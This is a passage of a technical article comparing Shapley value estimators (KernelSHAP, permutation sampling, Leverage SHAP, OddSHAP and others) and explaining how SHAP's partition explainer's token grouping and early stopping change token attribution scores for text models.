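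Two factors in w give more weight to very small and very large coalitions. The binomial coefficient divides the weight of each size among all coalitions of that size. A text of 100 tokens has 100 coalitions with one visible token and about $10^{29}$ with fifty, so each coalition of fifty gets almost no weight. The factor s(n − s) also lowers the total weight of the middle sizes, by about 25 times for size 50 compared with size 1. Once the constraint holds, a coalition's influence on the fitted scores is proportional to s(n − s), so a half-full coalition affects them more than a nearly empty one. Dividing by s(n − s) offsets this difference and gives every size equal influence, as in the Shapley formula.

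KernelSHAP's regression requires the kernel weights, but using the same weights as sampling probabilities is only a heuristic, as Musco and Witter point out. With 100 tokens, about 45% of the sampled coalitions have at most five tokens visible or at most five hidden. The SHAP library reduces the problem by evaluating every coalition of a given size once when the evaluation budget covers them all, instead of drawing the same ones repeatedly.

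The sample must also distinguish the tokens from one another. If two tokens are visible together or hidden together in every sampled coalition, the outputs determine the sum of their scores but not how to split it. The constraint provides one equation, so the sample must provide n − 1 more independent ones. A coalition and its complement count only once, because under the constraint they give equations for the same combination of scores. A sampler that draws complementary pairs therefore needs at least n − 1 pairs, or 2n evaluations including the blank and full texts. For a text of 100 tokens, that is 200 evaluations. Any random sample has some chance of providing too few independent equations. Mayer and Wüthrich conclude that KernelSHAP cannot be called unbiased, since in those cases it has no single estimate.

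The regression can have a unique solution that is still inaccurate. Suppose a run on the four-token example evaluates three pairs, one each for "not", "very" and "good". In each pair, the word is first the only visible token and then the only hidden one. The solution gives these words scores of -1, 0.5 and 1, and "film" gets -0.5 because the scores must add up to 0. Adding the pair for "film" improves the estimate. Each token's target is now the average of its effect when it is the only visible token and its effect when it is added last, which gives -1, 0.5, 1 and 0. These targets add up to 0.5 instead of 0, so the regression subtracts 0.125 from each. The resulting scores of -1.125, 0.375, 0.875 and -0.125 are close to the exact Shapley values, but "film" still has a small negative score although it never changes the output.

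### SHAP's defaults and the limit of ten features

SHAP's documentation gives the default number of samples as 2n + 2048, where n is the number of tokens. That is 2,088 samples for a text of 20 tokens and 2,448 for one of 200, so the number of evaluations per score falls from about 104 to about 12.

The default for the `l1_reg` argument, which controls feature selection, probably matters more for text. Since version 0.47.0 it has been `num_features(10)`, which selects ten features. The documentation describes the procedure as a debiased lasso. A lasso is a regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. KernelSHAP uses it to choose the features, then fits them again without the penalty to get their scores.

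On a text of 100 tokens, this should leave 90 tokens with a score of exactly zero. Efficiency still holds, so the net credit of those 90 goes to the ten selected tokens. In an extreme case where every token adds 0.1 and no tokens interact, each Shapley value is 0.1 and the total is 10. The ten selected tokens then average 1.0, ten times their true score. Real texts are less uniform, and the distortion is small if ten tokens account for nearly all the credit. But a zero no longer means that a token had no effect, and checking that the scores sum to the correct total will not reveal the problem.

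Users who want a score for every token in a 100-token text can set `l1_reg="num_features(100)"`. Alibi, another explanation library with a KernelSHAP explainer, also lists `0` and `False` as values that turn off feature selection. Counting the non-zero scores shows whether the setting worked. Before version 0.47.0, SHAP selected features with the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of features, whenever the run covered less than 20% of all coalitions. Otherwise, it did no feature selection. Upgrading SHAP can therefore change the KernelSHAP scores of a long text even if the model, masker and seed stay the same.

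### The permutation estimator

The permutation estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value more directly. For each token, it averages the change in the model's output when that token is added, using a random sample of the n! possible token orders.

The output after one token is also the starting point for the next, so an order takes n + 1 evaluations. Measuring each marginal contribution separately would take 2n, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, explain. SHAP's permutation explainer then goes through the same order backwards. One such pass on the example looks like this:

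| Order | Output after each token | Change credited |
|---|---|---|
| not, very, good, film | 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |
| film, good, very, not | 0, 2, 2, 0 | good +2, not -2 |

Averaging the two orders gives -1 for "not", 0 for "very", 1 for "good" and 0 for "film".

The two orders share the blank and full texts, so a pass needs 2n different evaluations, eight here. SHAP's documentation puts it at 2(n + 1), which counts the shared texts twice. The older `shap_values` interface makes ten passes by default, or 2,020 evaluations for 100 tokens by that count. The explainer can skip an evaluation when hiding a feature leaves the input unchanged. (It can also respect a partition tree, but then it no longer estimates the ordinary Shapley value.)

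Only the three-word term is split incorrectly. The single-word term for "good" always goes to "good". The term for "not" and "good" together, -3, goes to "good" in the forward order and to "not" in the reverse order, so each word correctly gets half. The three-word term, 1, goes to whichever of its words appears last, which is "good" in the forward order and "not" in the reverse order. Those two words receive 0.5 each and "very" receives nothing, when all three should receive 0.333. Another order could leave out a different word, and over many random orders the average shares approach 0.333.

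| Method | Evaluations | not | very | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward-and-reverse pass | 8 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP on four pairs | 10 | -1.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 | -0.125 |
| Exact Shapley values | 16 | -1.167 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0 |

KernelSHAP's total squared error is one eighth of the single pass's, whichever order the pass uses. However, some of KernelSHAP's error falls on a word that takes no part in the interaction. This cannot happen in a pass, because a token that never changes the output gets no credit.

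### Why pairing reduces the error

Paired sampling greatly reduces the variance of both estimators. KernelSHAP pairs each coalition with its complement, and permutation sampling pairs each order with its reverse. In the example, averaging two independent random orders gives "not" a score with a variance of 0.736, while averaging an order and its reverse gives a variance of 0.056 for the same number of evaluations. In general, according to Mitchell and colleagues, pairing multiplies the variance of independent sampling by one plus the correlation between the two members of a pair. Here the correlation is about -0.92, because "not" receives the penalty of -3 in exactly one of the two orders.

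The explanation for KernelSHAP took longer to find. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement. It contributes nothing to any Shapley value, because replacing S with its complement reverses the sign of the coefficient $c_i(S)$ but keeps its size, so equal outputs cancel. With paired samples, the regression separates into one problem for the odd part and another for the even part, and only the odd part affects the scores. Without pairing, the even part acts as noise.

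Pairwise interactions become harmless in this way. Let $z_i$ be 1 if token i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A two-token term has the form $z_iz_j$, and its odd part is

$$\tfrac12\big[z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)\big]=\tfrac12(z_i+z_j-1)$$

This is linear, so an additive formula fits it perfectly and gives each token half of the term. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if no interaction involves more than two tokens, paired KernelSHAP is exact as soon as its regression has a unique solution, and permutation sampling is exact after a single forward-and-reverse pass, whatever the token order. SHAP's documentation had already stated the result for permutation sampling, but they could find no published proof. Users can also compare two passes to detect interactions among three or more tokens, since any disagreement must come from them.

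*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extended the finding to models with interactions of any order. It fits the outputs with a polynomial that includes interaction terms, then computes the polynomial's Shapley values. Paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as fitting all pairwise terms, without having to fit them. At 100 tokens there are 4,950 such terms, so this avoids considerable computation.

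Pairing isn't guaranteed to help when the number of evaluations is fixed. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairs are never worse asymptotically, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, and the pairs need twice as many evaluations. *Adalina* (2026) counts both evaluations of each pair and gives an exact condition for its own family of estimators. Pairing lowers the mean squared error if and only if the product of the utilities of a coalition and its complement is positive on average. That product equals the square of the utility's even part minus the square of its odd part. Pairing therefore helps when the even part, which is noise that pairing removes, has a larger mean square than the odd part, which is the signal that pairing measures twice. In practice, pairing usually helps. With 10,000 samples, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found unpaired sampling worse on every dataset they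 tried.

Libraries differ in whether they sample in pairs. SHAP's KernelSHAP does, according to Musco and Witter, while the version in shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions, sets `pairing_trick=False` by default.

### Parts of a text that do not interact

Mayer and Wüthrich found that permutation sampling has a property, which they call additive recovery, that KernelSHAP lacks even when both use pairs. Suppose the output is a sum of parts, each depending on its own set of tokens, as might happen if a model scored the sentences of a review separately and added the results. A single order then gives each set its exact total credit, because tokens from other sets don't affect that set's part of the output and the changes made by its own tokens add up to its full contribution. Permutation sampling needs more orders only to divide the credit among the tokens within each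 set.

KernelSHAP lacks this property. In one test, nine players formed three separate groups with total Shapley values of 0.398, 3.564 and -0.795. One permutation pass reproduced all three totals, while KernelSHAP with 100 paired samples estimated the third as -0.940 instead of -0.795. In another test, two players interacted only with each other, and three more had complicated interactions among themselves. One permutation pass gave the first two players their exact Shapley values but estimated the fourth player's value as 1.481 instead of 0.600.

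The second result shows that a single pass gives little information about tokens with complex interactions. Language models rarely process sentences entirely independently, so the totals will be approximate on real text. Even so, the property favours permutation sampling when the reader mainly wants to know how much each sentence or paragraph contributed.

### Error bars

Mayer and Wüthrich show that, for large samples, the error of both estimators follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, with or without pairing. This is the usual Monte Carlo rate, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. They checked the KernelSHAP formula on their four-player exponential game by repeating the estimation 1,000 times at each sample size from 256 to 65,536, and the predicted spread matched the observed spread at every size.

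For the permutation estimator, turning this into error bars is simple. Record each token's score in each forward-and-reverse pass, treating a pass as one observation, since its two halves are not independent. If the scores of a token over M passes have standard deviation s, then

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt M},\qquad\text{95\% interval}=\hat\phi_i\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt M}$$

In the running example, "very" receives 0.5 in two thirds of all passes and 0 in the rest, so s is 0.236. Ten passes give a standard error of 0.075, and an interval of ±0.05 would take 86 passes. With only ten passes, it is safer to replace 1.96 with 2.26, the value from the t-distribution, because s is an estimate. To compare two tokens, it is better to compute the difference between their scores in every pass and put the interval around the average difference. Two separate intervals can mislead because the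 scores in a pass have a fixed sum and tend to move in opposite directions.

KernelSHAP needs a matrix calculation. For each sampled coalition, let $r_\ell$ be the residual, the output minus the fitted value. Let $x_\ell$ be a vector with one entry for every token except the last: that token's visibility (1 or 0) minus the visibility of the last token. Then the estimated covariance matrix of the first n − 1 scores is

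$$\frac1m\,J^{-1}KJ^{-1},\qquad J=\frac1m\sum_\ell x_\ell x_\ell^{\top},\qquad K=\frac1m\sum_\ell r_\ell^2\,x_\ell x_\ell^{\top}$$

The standard errors are the square roots of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries. The last score is the total minus the others, so its variance is the sum of all entries in the matrix. With paired samples, m counts pairs, and $r_\ell$ is half the difference between the residuals of the coalition and its complement. The formula assumes independent draws with probabilities proportional to w. It does not cover SHAP's default output, because the library evaluates every coalition of some sizes and then selects features. For that output, running the explainer with several seeds and measuring the spread of the scores is cruder but safer.

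According to RDocumentation, the R package *kernelshap* implements both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, and its sampling versions run until the standard errors are small enough. The package's reference manual adds that its KernelSHAP version is exact for up to eight features and otherwise combines exact calculations with paired sampling. SHAP's permutation explainer has an `error_bounds` argument that is off by default. The explainer's documentation does not define these bounds, so users should compare them with a hand calculation before relying on them.

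Error bars can be too narrow when an interaction involves many tokens. Each pass gives half of a k-token interaction term to the first of those tokens in the sampled order and half to the last, so each token has a 2/k chance of receiving a share. For a term of 20 tokens, a given token has a 35% chance of receiving nothing from it in ten passes. If the token has no other interactions, its score will then be identical in all ten passes and the calculated error will be zero, so an error of exactly zero after a few passes may be misleading.

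Whether KernelSHAP or permutation sampling is more accurate depends on whether they are compared at equal numbers of samples or equal numbers of model evaluations. In a ten-player game, Mayer and Wüthrich found permutation sampling clearly more accurate for the same number of samples. But a permutation pass takes 2n evaluations for n players, while a KernelSHAP pair takes two, and after adjusting for this, KernelSHAP was more accurate. The second comparison is the relevant one for text because model runs account for most of the computation.

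### Sampling by leverage and by regression adjustment

Attempts to improve on the basic samplers start with Ian Covert and Su-In Lee's 2021 paper, *Improving KernelSHAP*. They introduced paired sampling for KernelSHAP and conjectured the convergence rate that Mayer and Wüthrich later proved. They also devised a provably unbiased version, but Musco and Witter report that it was less accurate than the original.

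Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, keeps the regression but changes the sampling probabilities. The leverage score of a coalition measures how much influence its row has on a least-squares fit, and sampling by leverage is a standard way to shrink a large regression. The leverage of S has a closed form, $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, so there is no need to compute all $2^n$ scores. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. At 100 tokens, the ten most extreme sizes (1 to 5 and 95 to 99) get about 10% of the draws, compared with 45% in KernelSHAP.

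The method comes with a guarantee. With on the order of n log n evaluations, plus a term that grows as n/ε, the sampled scores fit all $2^n$ outputs almost as well as the exact Shapley values do: the squared error of the fit is at most 1 + ε times as large, with high probability. For the scores themselves this implies

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where γ compares what an additive formula fails to explain with what it explains. Strong interactions make γ large and the guarantee weak. In the four-token example γ is about 1.08, so the additive formula misses slightly more than it captures. The bound also leaves its constants unspecified, which makes it a statement about growth and no help in choosing a budget. Musco and Witter note that Chen and colleagues have since proved comparable guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

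On eight tabular datasets with tree models, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of SHAP's optimized KernelSHAP. The largest dataset has about 100 features, about as many as a paragraph has tokens. On that dataset, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for SHAP's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP thus came from pairing and from not repeating coalitions, which SHAP's version already does.

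Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use a regression as a first guess and correct it by sampling. They fit a simple function f to the sampled outputs, compute its Shapley values exactly, and estimate what it missed:

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac1m\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\big[v(S_\ell)-f(S_\ell)\big]\frac{c_i(S_\ell)}{p(S_\ell)}$$

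Without f, this would be plain sampling of the formula for $\phi_i$ given earlier, with a variance that depends on the squared outputs and is needlessly high when all the outputs are large and similar. Subtracting f makes the variance depend on the residuals instead. If f is linear and the method uses the same samples for fitting and correcting, the result is the same as Leverage SHAP. The gain comes from using a set of decision trees as f, because trees can represent interactions and their Shapley values are still quick to compute. Fitting f on one part of the sample, correcting it on the rest, and then swapping the parts makes the estimate unbiased.

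Across eight datasets, the best versions had error up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling, up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. With a small budget, the trees have too little training data, and the method does worse than KernelSHAP.

### Successors in 2026

OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose, uses their result about odd and even parts. It fits decision trees to paired samples, picks out the strongest interactions that belong to the odd part, and fits only those along with the single-token terms. By default it allows one term for every ten evaluations. Below ten evaluations per token it returns the Shapley values of the trees, so a text of 100 tokens needs more than 1,000 evaluations before the method does anything new. Its benchmark includes a text model, DistilBERT, which judged 30 film-review excerpts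 of 14 tokens each. That is short enough to compute exact Shapley values for comparison. The errors after 1,440 evaluations, about 9% of all coalitions, were:

| Estimator | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁵) | Compared with permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional factorial design | 160 | 2.6 times as large |
| Permutation sampling | 62 | – |
| PolySHAP with terms up to order three | 8.0 | 8 times smaller |
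| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 8 times smaller |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 13 times smaller |
| Regression-adjusted sampling with trees | 3.1 | 20 times smaller |

Of the six methods in the table, the tree-based ones, which choose their interactions from the data, did best on DistilBERT, and the factorial design did worst. The factorial design evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more tokens. It was among the best methods on several tabular datasets with tree models, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues attribute its poor result on DistilBERT to higher-order interactions that remain active in neural networks. PolySHAP's third-order terms did not improve on Leverage SHAP, possibly because it had to fit too many coefficients (469) for 1,440 evaluations.

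All these methods fix their sampling scheme in advance, whereas *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses earlier outputs to choose later coalitions. It maintains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every coalition along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and next evaluates the coalition expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. This works well with small budgets, but the added computation is slow, and one run of 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) makes the procedure between 233 and 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy, partly by modelling only the odd part of the value function.

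Across 14 games with budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget and needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. It did less well on text. On 14-token film reviews, its average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 at 256 evaluations and 1.7 at 8,192, which is enough to evaluate half of all coalitions. Its largest and most consistent lead was on tabular data with 64 or more features.

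Rundel and colleagues' measurements suggest that ShapleyOG's extra computation is worthwhile once an evaluation takes about a tenth of a second. A small classifier that processes masked texts in large batches usually takes much less time per text, and ShapleyOG is difficult to batch because it picks its coalitions one pair at a time. It seems more promising for a large language model behind a slow interface. For ordinary classifiers, Leverage SHAP and the regression-adjusted estimator are easier to adopt, and shapiq includes both.

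## How grouping and early stopping change the scores

The partition explainer's scores can differ from the Shapley values for two reasons. A completed run returns Owen values, which divide interactions between tokens according to the tree of token groups. If the run exhausts its budget first, some scores are also guesses, because the explainer divides the credit of each unsplit group equally among its tokens. A budget large enough to complete the run removes the guesses but not the difference caused by the tree.

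### How a tree divides an interaction

The explainer's recursion only subtracts and averages model outputs, so it is linear. The scores for the full output are therefore the sum of the scores that each interaction term would produce by itself, and we can trace one term at a time down the tree. The term m(S) is added to the output once all the tokens in S are visible.

Take a token i in S and a group containing i that the tree splits in two. If the sibling half contains no members of S, hiding or showing it makes no difference to the term, and i's share stays the same. If the sibling half does contain members of S, the term cannot appear while that half is hidden. One of the two contexts then contributes nothing, so averaging them halves i's share. Let $k_i(S)$ be the number of splits above i that separate it from at least one other member of S. Then

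$$\Omega_i=\sum_{S\ni i}m(S)\,2^{-k_i(S)},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Besner (2021), in *Harsanyi support levels solutions*, gives the general version for trees that split groups into any number of parts. Each split above token i divides the term by the number of parts that contain at least one of the term's members. With two parts, that number is 1 or 2.

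A single-token term goes entirely to its token under both formulas. Exactly one split separates the two tokens of a pair, so each gets half, which again matches the Shapley value. Agreement ends at three tokens. The first split to separate them leaves one token alone on its side, and that token gets 1/2 while the other two get 1/4 each. No binary tree can produce the Shapley share of 1/3. The whole difference between the two sets of scores therefore comes from terms of order three and above:

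$$\Omega_i-\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\ge 3}m(S)\left(2^{-k_i(S)}-\frac{1}{|S|}\right)$$

According to a note in the source code of SHAP's partition explainer, its Owen values equal the Shapley values for linear models. The Owen value formula implies that this also holds for any model without interactions among three or more features. Paired KernelSHAP and a single forward-and-reverse permutation pass are exact for the same models, so all three methods should return identical scores for them. If a completed partition run disagrees with converged permutation scores, some tokens must be interacting in sets of three or more.

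How much this matters on real text depends on the size of those higher-order terms. Kang and colleagues found that low-order terms reproduce most outputs, which suggests that the difference is modest in many cases. Fulop compared the two kinds of score on a model that predicts Californian house prices from eight features. The tree-based scores were close to the exact Shapley values for most of the 100 districts plotted. This is weak evidence about language, however, because a house-price model has no equivalent of "not very good".

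### The same text under different trees

In "not very good film", the tree affects only how the three-word term, m(not, very, good) = 1, is split among its words. The tree {not, very}, {good, film} first separates "good" from "not" and "very", so "good" gets 0.5 of the term and the other two get 0.25 each. The earlier worked run used this tree, and "good" scored 1.

If the tree instead keeps the phrase together and sets "film" apart, as in {{not, {very, good}}, film}, the top split doesn't separate any members of the interaction, so it doesn't affect their shares. The next split isolates "not", which gets 0.5. "Good" now scores 0.75 and "not" scores -1, although the model, the mask and every model output are unchanged. This tree is a chain, so its scores differ from the Shapley values even though a complete run evaluates all 16 coalitions.

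López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, found a simple link between the two values. If a player set is grouped in every possible way that has the same number of groups of the same sizes, the average of the Owen values is the Shapley value. Four tokens form two pairs in three ways:

| Grouping | not | very | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {not, very}, {good, film} | -1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
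| {not, film}, {very, good} | -1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| {not, good}, {very, film} | -1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | -1.167 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0 |

The same holds for nested trees. Averaging over every assignment of tokens to the positions of a fixed tree treats all tokens alike, which restores full symmetry. Averaging also preserves efficiency, linearity and the dummy property. Only the Shapley value has all four properties, so the average is the Shapley value.

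Averaging the explainer's scores over several random trees could recover the Shapley values only if the trees included groups of words that are not neighbours, and SHAP's text masker never builds such groups. When every group consists of neighbouring words, the first split to separate three tokens always isolates the leftmost or the rightmost. The middle token therefore gets 1/4 of the term in every tree, a quarter less than its Shapley share, and averaging over more trees cannot correct this. In the example, "very" scores 0.25 instead of 0.333 however the masker groups the words.

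The way SHAP builds its trees tends to increase the credit punctuation receives. In "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the exclamation mark joins its clause only after the clause's four words have merged. If the model responds to "great", "movie" and the exclamation mark together, the exclamation mark gets half the credit for that joint effect and the two words get a quarter each.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, object to neighbour-only groups for a different reason. In their example, "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", they consider the pair "Even" and "sorrow" vital although the words are not adjacent. Their method builds trees that can join distant words. The objection is sound for explanations that display a score for each group, since no group in a neighbour-only tree contains just those two words. It matters less for the token scores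 of a completed partition run, because the run splits a pair interaction equally between the two words however far apart they are. Word position affects the scores only through interactions among three or more words.

With four tokens, the shape of the tree matters as well. Suppose a model responds to the idiom "out of the blue" only when all four words are visible, and that this adds 8 to the output:

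| Tree | out | of | the | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, splitting words off from the left | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain, splitting words off from the right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Balanced: {out, of}, {the, blue} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The four words are equally necessary, so the differences between their scores in the first two rows come only from the tree. These differences grow quickly with the number of tokens. In a ten-token interaction on a chain, the token split off first gets 256 times the score of the last one.

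A balanced tree does not guarantee equal shares either, because the interacting tokens may be spread unevenly over it. In a balanced tree of eight tokens, an interaction among the first, fifth, seventh and eighth is divided into shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as on a chain.

### Which axioms survive

Winter's *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989) defines the multi-level value by its axioms. As Besner restates the theorem, this is the only value for a given tree that satisfies efficiency, the dummy property, additivity and a restricted form of symmetry. Two groups that contribute equally must get equal totals only if they are siblings in the tree. A token in a binary tree has one sibling, so symmetry can require it to get the same credit as at most one other token.

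In a nine-player example from Besner, grouping gives two equivalent players different scores. Players 5 and 7 take part in exactly the same interactions, and both have a Shapley value of 5.2. In the tree, player 5 first pairs with player 6, and player 7 then joins the pair as a single player. Player 5 receives a score of 3.75 and player 7 a score of 7.

*A note on the per capita Shapley support levels value* describes the same effect, known as the Harsanyi paradox, for the Owen value. When the players in two groups are interchangeable, each member of the larger group can get less than each member of the smaller one. In text, a fragment of a long name and a short whole word may therefore have very different scores even if the model depends on them equally, so it is safer to compare the word with the complete name.

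Splits inside a group leave its total score unchanged. Besner calls this the level game property. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses the property for models of networks that change over time, where the scores of an event's features add up to the Shapley value of the event. A group's total can be read as its Shapley value in this way when all the groups are at one level. In a nested binary tree, the total for a low-level phrase also depends on the splits above it.

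*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) gives a different set of axioms for the Owen value, replacing the dummy property with a group version: if adding a whole group never changes the output, every feature in it must score zero. The Owen value does not satisfy this version. Suppose a group has two tokens, one that always adds 1 to the output and one that always subtracts 1. Adding the whole group never changes the output, but the tokens correctly get Owen values of 1 and -1.

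They drop the ordinary dummy property because, they say, it would deny credit to redundant features, such as pixels whose neighbours carry the same information. But redundant features are not dummies, since each one affects the output when the others are hidden. If "superb" and "excellent" are each enough to make a review positive, hiding one leaves the other to change the output, so both get credit. Winter's theorem keeps the ordinary property, which is more useful for text because it guarantees that, in a completed run, a token that never affects the model's output scores zero.

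### When the budget runs out

An explainer that stops early loses that guarantee. The table shows a run that splits the tree {not, very}, {good, film} one group at a time. The evaluations include the blank and full texts.

| Evaluations | What the explainer has split | not | very | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the whole text | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | also "good film", with "not very" hidden | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1 | 0 |
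| 6 | or instead "not very", with "good film" visible | -1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | both of these | -1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

After one split, "film" scores as much as "good", although the model ignores "film". "Very" has a negative score, even though its Owen and Shapley values are both positive, because it receives half of its group's credit, most of which belongs to "not". At six evaluations, the scores are correct for either "good" and "film" or "not" and "very", depending on a random choice between the two groups waiting to be split, which have equal priority.

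In this example, stopping early changes the scores far more than the tree does. After four evaluations, the squared distance from the completed run's scores is 1.625, which is 39 times the squared distance between the completed run's scores and the Shapley values (0.042). This ratio will vary from text to text. The tree changes how interacting tokens share their credit, whereas early stopping can transfer credit to tokens that have no effect on the output.

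Stopping early can also distort the scores of a model with no interactions. If "good" always adds 2 and "film" adds nothing, an estimator that stops before splitting "good film" gives each word a score of 1.

Fulop found that SHAP's clustering tree gave small scores to many features of a model that predicts the winners of matches in the video game League of Legends. Fulop considered the scores too scattered to be useful and blamed the way the binary tree spreads credit, but early stopping may account for them. The model has 67 features, which need about 3,000 evaluations on a balanced tree. If the run used the default budget of 500, it stopped after about a sixth of them, and equal sharing alone would have produced many small scores.

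Linearity fails too, because the outputs determine which groups the explainer splits. Two runs stopped early on different outputs may split different parts of the text, so adding their scores may not give the scores for the summed output. To find out why a classifier scored one class above another, it is better to explain the difference between the two class outputs than to subtract the scores from two stopped runs.

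The scores still satisfy efficiency, because neither splitting a group nor sharing its credit equally changes the total. The scores in every row of the table add up to 0, as they should. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the credit is assigned to the right tokens.

### Groups whose words cancel

The explainer takes groups with a large net effect from its queue first, so it reaches a group whose words' effects cancel out later, even if that group contains the most influential words in the text.

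Suppose a long review contains "superb acting, dreadful script", where "superb" adds 3 to the output, "dreadful" subtracts 3, and neither interacts with anything else. If the tree has these four words in one group, the group's net change is 0 in every context. Its priority is also 0, so the explainer first splits every other group that has a net effect, even those that barely change the output. If the budget runs out before it splits this group, "superb" and "dreadful" both score 0. The scores still have the correct sum, because 3 and -3 add up to 0, but a reader would conclude that the two words with the largest effects didn't affect the output.

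Partial cancellation only delays the splitting of a group. A group whose words add 3 and subtract 2.5 gets the same priority as a group with an effect of 0.5. Interactions can make this worse, since the effects within a group may cancel in one context but not in another, so its tokens get a mix of measured and shared credit.

The pseudo-code of Rashid and colleagues orders groups by weight alone, so it would split the cancelling group along with others of the same weight. This protects against cancellation but uses just as many evaluations on groups whose words have no effect. Neither order is better for every text. SHAP's is riskier for mixed reviews, balanced arguments and other texts where opposing words are close together.

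Grouping words by grammar makes cancellation more likely, because negation joins words with opposite effects into one phrase. The groups that make the most sense to a reader can therefore be the last ones the explainer examines. For example, a tree based on grammar would keep "not very good" together, as in {{not, {very, good}}, film}. Neither the phrase nor "film" changes the output, so all the waiting items have priority 0 after the first split, and a run that stopped there would give every word a score of 0. The other tree, which separates "not" from "good" against the grammar, already has its final scores after eight evaluations.

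### Grouping as a deliberate choice

Someone who wants to know how much a phrase contributed may have good reason to treat the phrase as a unit, so these differences don't make Owen values inferior to Shapley values.

The best argument for grouping tokens is that some have no meaning separately. Suppose the tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three fragments, and the model responds to "not unwatchable" only when "not" and all the fragments are visible. The Shapley value divides this four-token term equally, giving 1/4 to "not" and 3/4 to "unwatchable". If the tokenizer had kept "unwatchable" whole, each word would have got 1/2. The credit for "not" therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the other word, even though the split has no bearing on what the words mean. A tree that joins the fragments first gives each word 1/2 whether or not "unwatchable" is split.

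A second argument for grouping a phrase is that texts containing only part of the phrase then affect only the scores of its own words. Without grouping, a Shapley estimator evaluates texts that contain "out of" and "blue" but not "the", and the outputs on these texts affect the scores of all the other words that interact with the idiom.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually gives one score to a complete answer, which provides little information about which parts earned it. SCAR divides the score among the parts and rewards each as the model finishes writing it. The parts are single tokens in very short answers, phrases from a grammatical parser in medium-length ones, and sentences in long ones. To save computation, SCAR arranges these parts in a hierarchy and computes Owen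 values, so parts in other groups appear only as whole blocks. Training was faster and reached higher rewards than with a single final score. This result supports assigning credit to phrases and sentences in training, but it doesn't measure how close the values are to Shapley values.

Keeping groups whole may also make an explanation harder to manipulate. Fulop used criminal-history records from Florida to repeat an attack that Slack and colleagues devised in 2020. The attacked model bases its predictions on race for real records, but not for records it classifies as artificial ones created by an explainer. The partition explainer's scores revealed this bias and KernelSHAP's did not, although the partition explainer also gave large values to some unrelated features. According to Fulop, this is because masking whole groups produces records closer to real ones. The test covered one type of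 attack on tabular data, and Fulop warns against assuming that other attacks would also fail.

SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an example notebook from an older version of the documentation, defends leaving groups unsplit on the grounds that credit for a continuous stretch of input makes sense for text and images, although sharing credit among the columns of a table can be undesirable. This is a fair defence of reporting one score for a whole phrase. It is less convincing for the explainer's default output, which gives each token a separate score and doesn't mark the scores that came from dividing a group's credit equally. According to the notebook, SHAP's Exact and Permutation explainers can follow the same tree without leaving any credit on unsplit groups, and all three explainers agree when the number of evaluations is unlimited.

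The main argument against grouping is that someone has to choose how to build the tree, and the scores are only as meaningful as its groups. All the arguments above depend on the groups matching real units. SHAP's text masker builds its groups mostly from the size and position of neighbouring pieces, and some of them, such as {not, very} and {good, film}, aren't units a reader would recognize.

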